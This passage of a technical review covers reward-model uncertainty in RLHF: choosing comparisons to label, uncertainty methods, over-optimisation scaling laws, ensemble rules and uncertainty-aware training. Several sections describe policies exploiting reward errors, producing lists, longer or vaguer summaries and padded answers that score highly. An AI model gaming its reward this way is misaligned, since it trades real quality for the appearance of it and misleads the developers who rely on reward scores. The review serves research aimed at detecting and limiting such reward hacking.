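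Control tasks may suit these rules better because their reward models are usually small networks with random starting weights, so they don't inherit the same pretrained features. This would support Gleave and Irving's explanation, but control tasks and summarization differ in many other ways.

For language, Melo and colleagues obtained the clearest saving, using the same human comparisons as Gleave and Irving. They trained an ensemble of adapters on top of a frozen language model. Choosing comparisons by mutual information alone gave no benefit on Reddit summaries, which agrees with the earlier result. They noticed that this rule kept picking near-duplicates, so only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. The data held only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and when one comparison for a prompt looked uncertain, the others often did too.

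BAL-PM chooses which examples to label using the reward model's uncertainty plus a bonus for prompts unlike those already in the training set. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same performance on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries. The saving on Reddit was about the same with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. Removing either the uncertainty or the bonus made the method worse, so uncertainty contributed to the saving. However, the experiments measured only how well the reward model predicted human choices, and did not include training a language model with it.

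Near-duplicates probably don't fully explain why Gleave and Irving's rules failed, because those rules picked one comparison at a time from 16 random ones, which made it harder to pick many with the same prompt.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, question whether the most uncertain pair is the right one to label. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, chose two of the responses, and had another language model judge which was better. They used the resulting data to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table gives the gain in benchmark score over the starting model.

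| Rule for choosing pairs | Reward model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

They treat differences below 0.02 for reward models, and below 0.008 for language models, as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for training reward models, and was worse for fine-tuning. The rule that did best also uses uncertainty, but picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible reward of one response and the lowest plausible reward of the other. Such pairs tend to have a clear winner, so their labels are less noisy.

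*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested whether better-chosen comparisons produce a more useful reward model. The reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks and favoured the paper's method over the other rules for choosing comparisons, though the improvement over the strongest rule was smaller. Since the judges were also reward models, they may make some of the same mistakes as the tested models.

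*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from selecting the training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule picked the prompts for which the model's responses had the highest entropy, and then the response pairs with the largest reward margins implied by the model. Models trained on these pairs had no higher win rates than models trained on randomly chosen ones, and each round took about 20 times as long. The rule did prevent some training runs of a small model, Gemma-2B, from collapsing.

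This is weaker evidence against uncertainty than it looks. The model is most confident about the ordering of the pairs with the largest margins, so half of the rule selects for confidence. Oh and colleagues also tested only this rule, and only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

For language, the most uncertain comparisons are often not the most useful, because they may be near-duplicates or raters may be split on them. The successful rules for selecting comparisons add something that disagreement between models doesn't provide, such as variety among prompts or a clear difference in quality.

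### Confident and wrong

Most of these studies test one uncertainty method and judge it by the labels it saves. RewardUQ compares four methods directly:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of 8 adapters;
- dropout with 20 random patterns, in a language model trained with DPO;
- the Laplace approximation, applied to a linear final layer on a frozen language model.

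It applied them to Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models already trained further as reward models. It trained on three comparison datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

Each method gives a response a reward and an uncertainty u. RewardUQ turns these into an interval that extends β × u on either side of the reward, where β is a setting. If the intervals of two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which one people prefer counts as confident. The confident-and-wrong rate is the share of all pairs for which the prediction is confident but the response that people rejected has the higher reward.

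This rate means little by itself. A large enough β makes every interval overlap, which brings the rate down to zero because the model is never confident. RewardUQ therefore also counts the pairs that are confident and right, and combines the two in a ranking score. Here are two invented models, each right about 80 of 100 pairs:

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
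| Model A | 60 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 30 | 1 | 0.33 |

Model A scores much higher despite making five times as many confident mistakes. It may be the right choice for someone who wants as many reliable predictions as possible, but someone mainly worried about exaggerated rewards might prefer model B.

The test for confidence is also stricter than it needs to be, because it uses a separate interval for each reward and ignores the correlation between them. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across the ensemble. With β at 2, the intervals stop overlapping only when the margin exceeds 4. But the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a margin of 0.9 is two standard deviations from zero. The test may therefore label some predictions unconfident even though nearly all the models agree on the ordering.

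The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the set of 62,000 pairs. The starting model mattered most. Models that started from Skywork were right more often, and more often both confident and right, than those that started from plain Qwen3. The difference was largest for the two methods that keep the language model frozen, since they depend entirely on its features. With plain Qwen3, these two methods did worse than adapters and dropout.

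A good starting model helps partly because it has already learned from more data. The Skywork models were trained on about 26 million comparisons, over 400 times as many as in the smallest of the three sets. The frozen methods may also inherit any bias in those comparisons, such as a preference for long answers, without showing any uncertainty about it.

The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence. The share of pairs that models ranked confidently and correctly rose with size, while the share they ranked confidently but incorrectly fell more slowly. A larger reward model may therefore make many more confident predictions without eliminating the confident mistakes.

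The methods differed less in calibration. The preference probabilities usually had a calibration error below 0.10. RewardUQ also checked whether people's choices were consistent with the upper and lower bounds on these probabilities, and the error was usually below 0.04. But very wide bounds pass this check easily, since bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have no error.

RewardUQ left out tests in which a language model trains against the reward model, because training would add other influences on the results. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it leaves open how they behave during such training, where mistakes do the most harm. The pairs in RewardBench are fixed in advance, while training searches for responses with high rewards, including any whose rewards are too high by mistake. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward that is too high but has low estimated uncertainty.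 Such responses would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary pairs, but a search through 1,000 responses would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

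## Using reward uncertainty while optimising a policy

The policy is the language model that developers optimise against a reward model. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This does not train the policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

### Over-optimisation

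Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

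They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed these formulas, where a sets the early gain and b the later loss:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

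Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well.

### Why the highest reward is usually too high

Suppose the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward equals quality plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Both follow bell curves centred on zero. The error averages zero over all responses, but not over the winners of best-of-n selection:

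| Responses per prompt | Average reward of the winner | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Because quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's reward is error. The winner's quality still rises with n, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this effect alone can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

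*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. The paper assumes that quality has a maximum and that errors don't depend on quality. With bell-curve errors, more responses always help. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality levels off as responses are added. With errors that are extreme even more often, such as Student's t errors, a very high reward is eventually almost no evidence of quality, and the winner is no better than a random response.

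Even normally distributed errors can cause problems if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose good answers have an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A good answer gets a higher reward than a bad one 62% of the time. But among 32 answers of each kind, there is a 79% chance that at least one bad answer has a reward above 5, and only a 0.1% chance that at least one good answer does. Choosing the highest-reward answer of the 64 would therefore usually return a bad one. If the reward model also output an estimate of its error for each answer, a system could discount the unreliable rewards.

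Using reward uncertainty while optimising a policy requires uncertainty estimates that are accurate for the responses with the highest rewards. Best-of-64 sampling selects a response from the top 1% of rewards 47% of the time. If two reward models differ only in how they rank the top 0.1% of responses, a bound proved by Gui and colleagues implies that the average quality of the responses they select with best-of-4 can differ by at most 0.4% of the quality range. With best-of-4,000, the limit is 98%. Similarly, an uncertainty estimate that is wrong only for the top responses can go unnoticed when few responses are sampled.

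### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The best policy is found by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If two responses start out equally probable and one has a reward 1 point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other when β is 1, and 55 times as probable when β is 0.25. The increase is the same whether the extra point reflects better quality or an error in the reward. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving towards responses with unreliable rewards.

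In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward at a given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

How far the policy can usefully move depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit by assuming that the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and provides no information about any others. Even a perfect judge of those responses could do no better than pick the best one. If all of them are possible answers to the prompt, then for a KL divergence of K,

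average gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2M))

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of this limit by only 37%. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 nats more divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, the highest gold reward grew almost exactly with the square root of ln M (R² of 0.992), but ln M fitted nearly as well (0.990). They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy. They also found each peak using gold rewards, which a developer wouldn't have.

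### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's rewards into one:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a plainer response a reward of 1. The plainer response scores 1 under all three rules because the models agree on it. The suspicious response scores 1.2 under the mean, −2 under the minimum, and −0.08 under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, so it ranks higher only under the mean.

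Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, using labels from a larger gold model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They combined the five models' scores using the mean, the minimum or the variance rule. With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, all three improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

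They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble works if at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. Penalising variance works if members disagree about the responses that are overestimated. Both methods also require centring the members' rewards first.

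### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* tested how much the source of the members' differences matters. It pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, which also gave them different samples of text. It then fine-tuned each copy five times, for 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time on two of the tasks.

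The table shows how often the winner of best-of-n selection beat an ordinary response on Reddit summaries, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes ensemble members too similar. The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

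Ensemble members with different pretraining still shared errors, and reinforcement learning amplified them. About 50% of the assistant's answers were formatted as lists, up from about 8% in the human comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. All the members rewarded each of these changes, so a penalty for disagreement would have had little effect.

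These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that *Helping or Herding?* used human preferences, which can contain a slight but consistent liking for longer summaries. This can push every reward model in the same direction, unlike the randomly flipped labels that Coste and colleagues used.

The amount of over-optimisation measured also depended on the judge. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model can make the same errors.

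### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, such as the spread of an ensemble's rewards. An imagined adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p. The cautious reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach of

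average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)

To find it, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), and let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, so that Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z. Writing out the KL divergence of Q from Q* gives

KL(Q, Q*) = KL(Q, p) + (average of r under Q)/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging turns the adversary's total into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β ln Z

The first term is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The lowest value is therefore

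cautious reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. As β grows, this approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If p is a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Without an adversary, uncertainty has the opposite effect. The best policy multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(r/β), so averaging this factor over the possible rewards gives

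optimistic reward = β ln E[exp(r/β)]

This is never below the mean, because the exponential raises high rewards by more than it lowers low ones. The table shows the results of the formulas for the response with eight rewards of 2 and two of −2, which has a mean of 1.2. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of members, so the variance is 2.84.

| β | Cautious reward | Variance formula | Optimistic reward |
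|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.46 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 | 1.94 |

At β = 0.25, the variance formula gives −4.49, although every member scored the response at −2 or higher. The formula would therefore rank this response below one that all ten members scored at −3, even though every member scored this one higher. The exact formula can't do this, because its result is never below the lowest member's score.

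Hahami and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the shape of p. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. But a bell curve fits badly when a few members strongly flag a response, which is also when caution is most useful.

They also suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to choose λ. At the β of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO, this would make λ 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues note that the two settings have different roles and don't have to be equal. Their paper contains no experiments, and the formula depends on p accurately reflecting how far the rewards could be wrong.

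Optimism makes sense when trying a response brings feedback that can correct a mistaken reward. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies in a way that approximates Thompson sampling. On molecular design tasks, the variance of the rewards implied by the ensemble correlated almost perfectly with the squared error. Gleave and Irving found a correlation of at most 0.36 for summaries, so this result may not carry over to human preferences. If nobody checks the responses, optimism rewards the policy for finding responses whose rewards are uncertain.

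*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward before selecting the best of n responses, and gives a theoretical guarantee for this cautious rule. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features and assumes that the training data leave some directions among those features unexplored. The penalty grows with the part of a response that lies in those directions. The bound on the remaining error doesn't grow with n, so the cautious rule beats ordinary best-of-n once n is large enough, provided the quality of the responses it selects keeps rising. The guarantee requires that the uncertainty measure the unexplored part correctly and that true quality not depend on that part. The penalty would not correct a reward model that overrates long summaries, because length varies in the training data.

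### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. Suppose J judges, which can be reward models or language models that score responses, have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

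Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. As ρ rises, the averaged reward becomes less reliable while disagreement falls. The table uses five judges with σ² = 1. Its last column gives an upper limit on the average amount by which a response's reward exceeds its quality when the system picks the response with the highest reward out of 32.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Limit on overstatement |
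|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.9, five judges are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and they disagree a tenth as much as five independent judges would. The limit grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from 32 to 1,024 raises it by 41%. The limit assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution.

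The judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared part of their errors. If all five give a response a 2, its quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 2. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a check of the answer. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because when it is wrong, the others appear to share an error. Two outside measures can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, which is hard to ensure with two similar language models.

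Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining five reward models on 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers to each. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The mean picked a right answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance rule for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak and got only about 3% of them right, so this test could have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

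### Checking the responses with the highest rewards

If outside evidence is necessary, it is most useful when collected on the responses that selection is likely to return. Gui and colleagues propose sorting the responses to each prompt by reward and checking whether those at the top are better than average. They call this tail calibration. It depends only on the order of the rewards, so arbitrary constants and scales don't affect it.

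The test covered 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average response. All six exceptions involved writing code. With the reward model Nemotron-340B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a success rate 7.6 percentage points lower than choosing one at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, the success rate peaked when choosing from two programs and was 5.9 points lower when choosing from 32.

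The remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half the prompts and tested it on the other half. In the six failing combinations, this raised the success rate by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. Tail calibration predicted where a limit would help with an AUROC of 0.983. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972, so tail calibration's main advantage is that it shows which values of n are risky. A measure based only on the spread of the highest rewards had an AUROC of 0.355, worse than guessing, which fits the argument that scores alone are not enough.

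This test works only where someone can check the answers, and it covers values of n only up to the number of responses checked for each prompt. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of rewards would barely show with 32 responses per prompt.

### Tests that train the policy

Selection leaves the policy unchanged, but reinforcement learning keeps changing which responses the reward model has to score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) tests whether uncertainty helps here by multiplying the KL penalty for each response by the variance σ² of its reward. The best policy then multiplies each starting probability by exp((r − c)/σ² − 1), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The paper's formula omits c, without which the result would depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. If the only two responses have equal rewards and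 starting probabilities but variances of 1 and 4, their probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26.

Each setup compared 80 policies trained with ordinary PPO to 80 trained with the modified penalty. In one setup, ten reward models supplied the rewards and variances for training the small language model GPT-2. A larger reward model then evaluated the results. The modified penalty reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, but did not significantly change the average reward.

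The other six setups, with two larger models, also showed a lower risk, but they were easier tests because the variance was exactly right by construction. A language model gave each response a range of possible scores, training used a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the truth. The supporting theory also assumes known variances and independent errors, so it doesn't cover the shared mistakes that *Helping or Herding?* found. The modified penalty is stronger than the ordinary one wherever the variance exceeds 1, so some of the benefit may come from the policy changing less overall.

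More conservative training keeps a policy closer to its starting model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that when this is done on a fixed dataset, the policy can exploit reward errors more when it later trains on its own new responses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes how much each response counts during training. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and normalises each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In one example with four responses, a concise, useful answer gets a reward of 8, and a padded one full of buzzwords mistakenly gets 20. The average is 9, so the normalised reward is −0.15 for the useful answer and 1.66 for the padded one, and training makes the useful answer less probable.

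One method has the reward model predict a range for each reward and gives responses with wide ranges less influence on training. Policies trained this way reportedly exploit reward errors less than those trained with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. Conformal prediction sets the width of the ranges, but its guarantee no longer holds once training moves the policy away from the responses in the calibration set. Restoring the guarantee would require new ratings of the policy's current responses during training.
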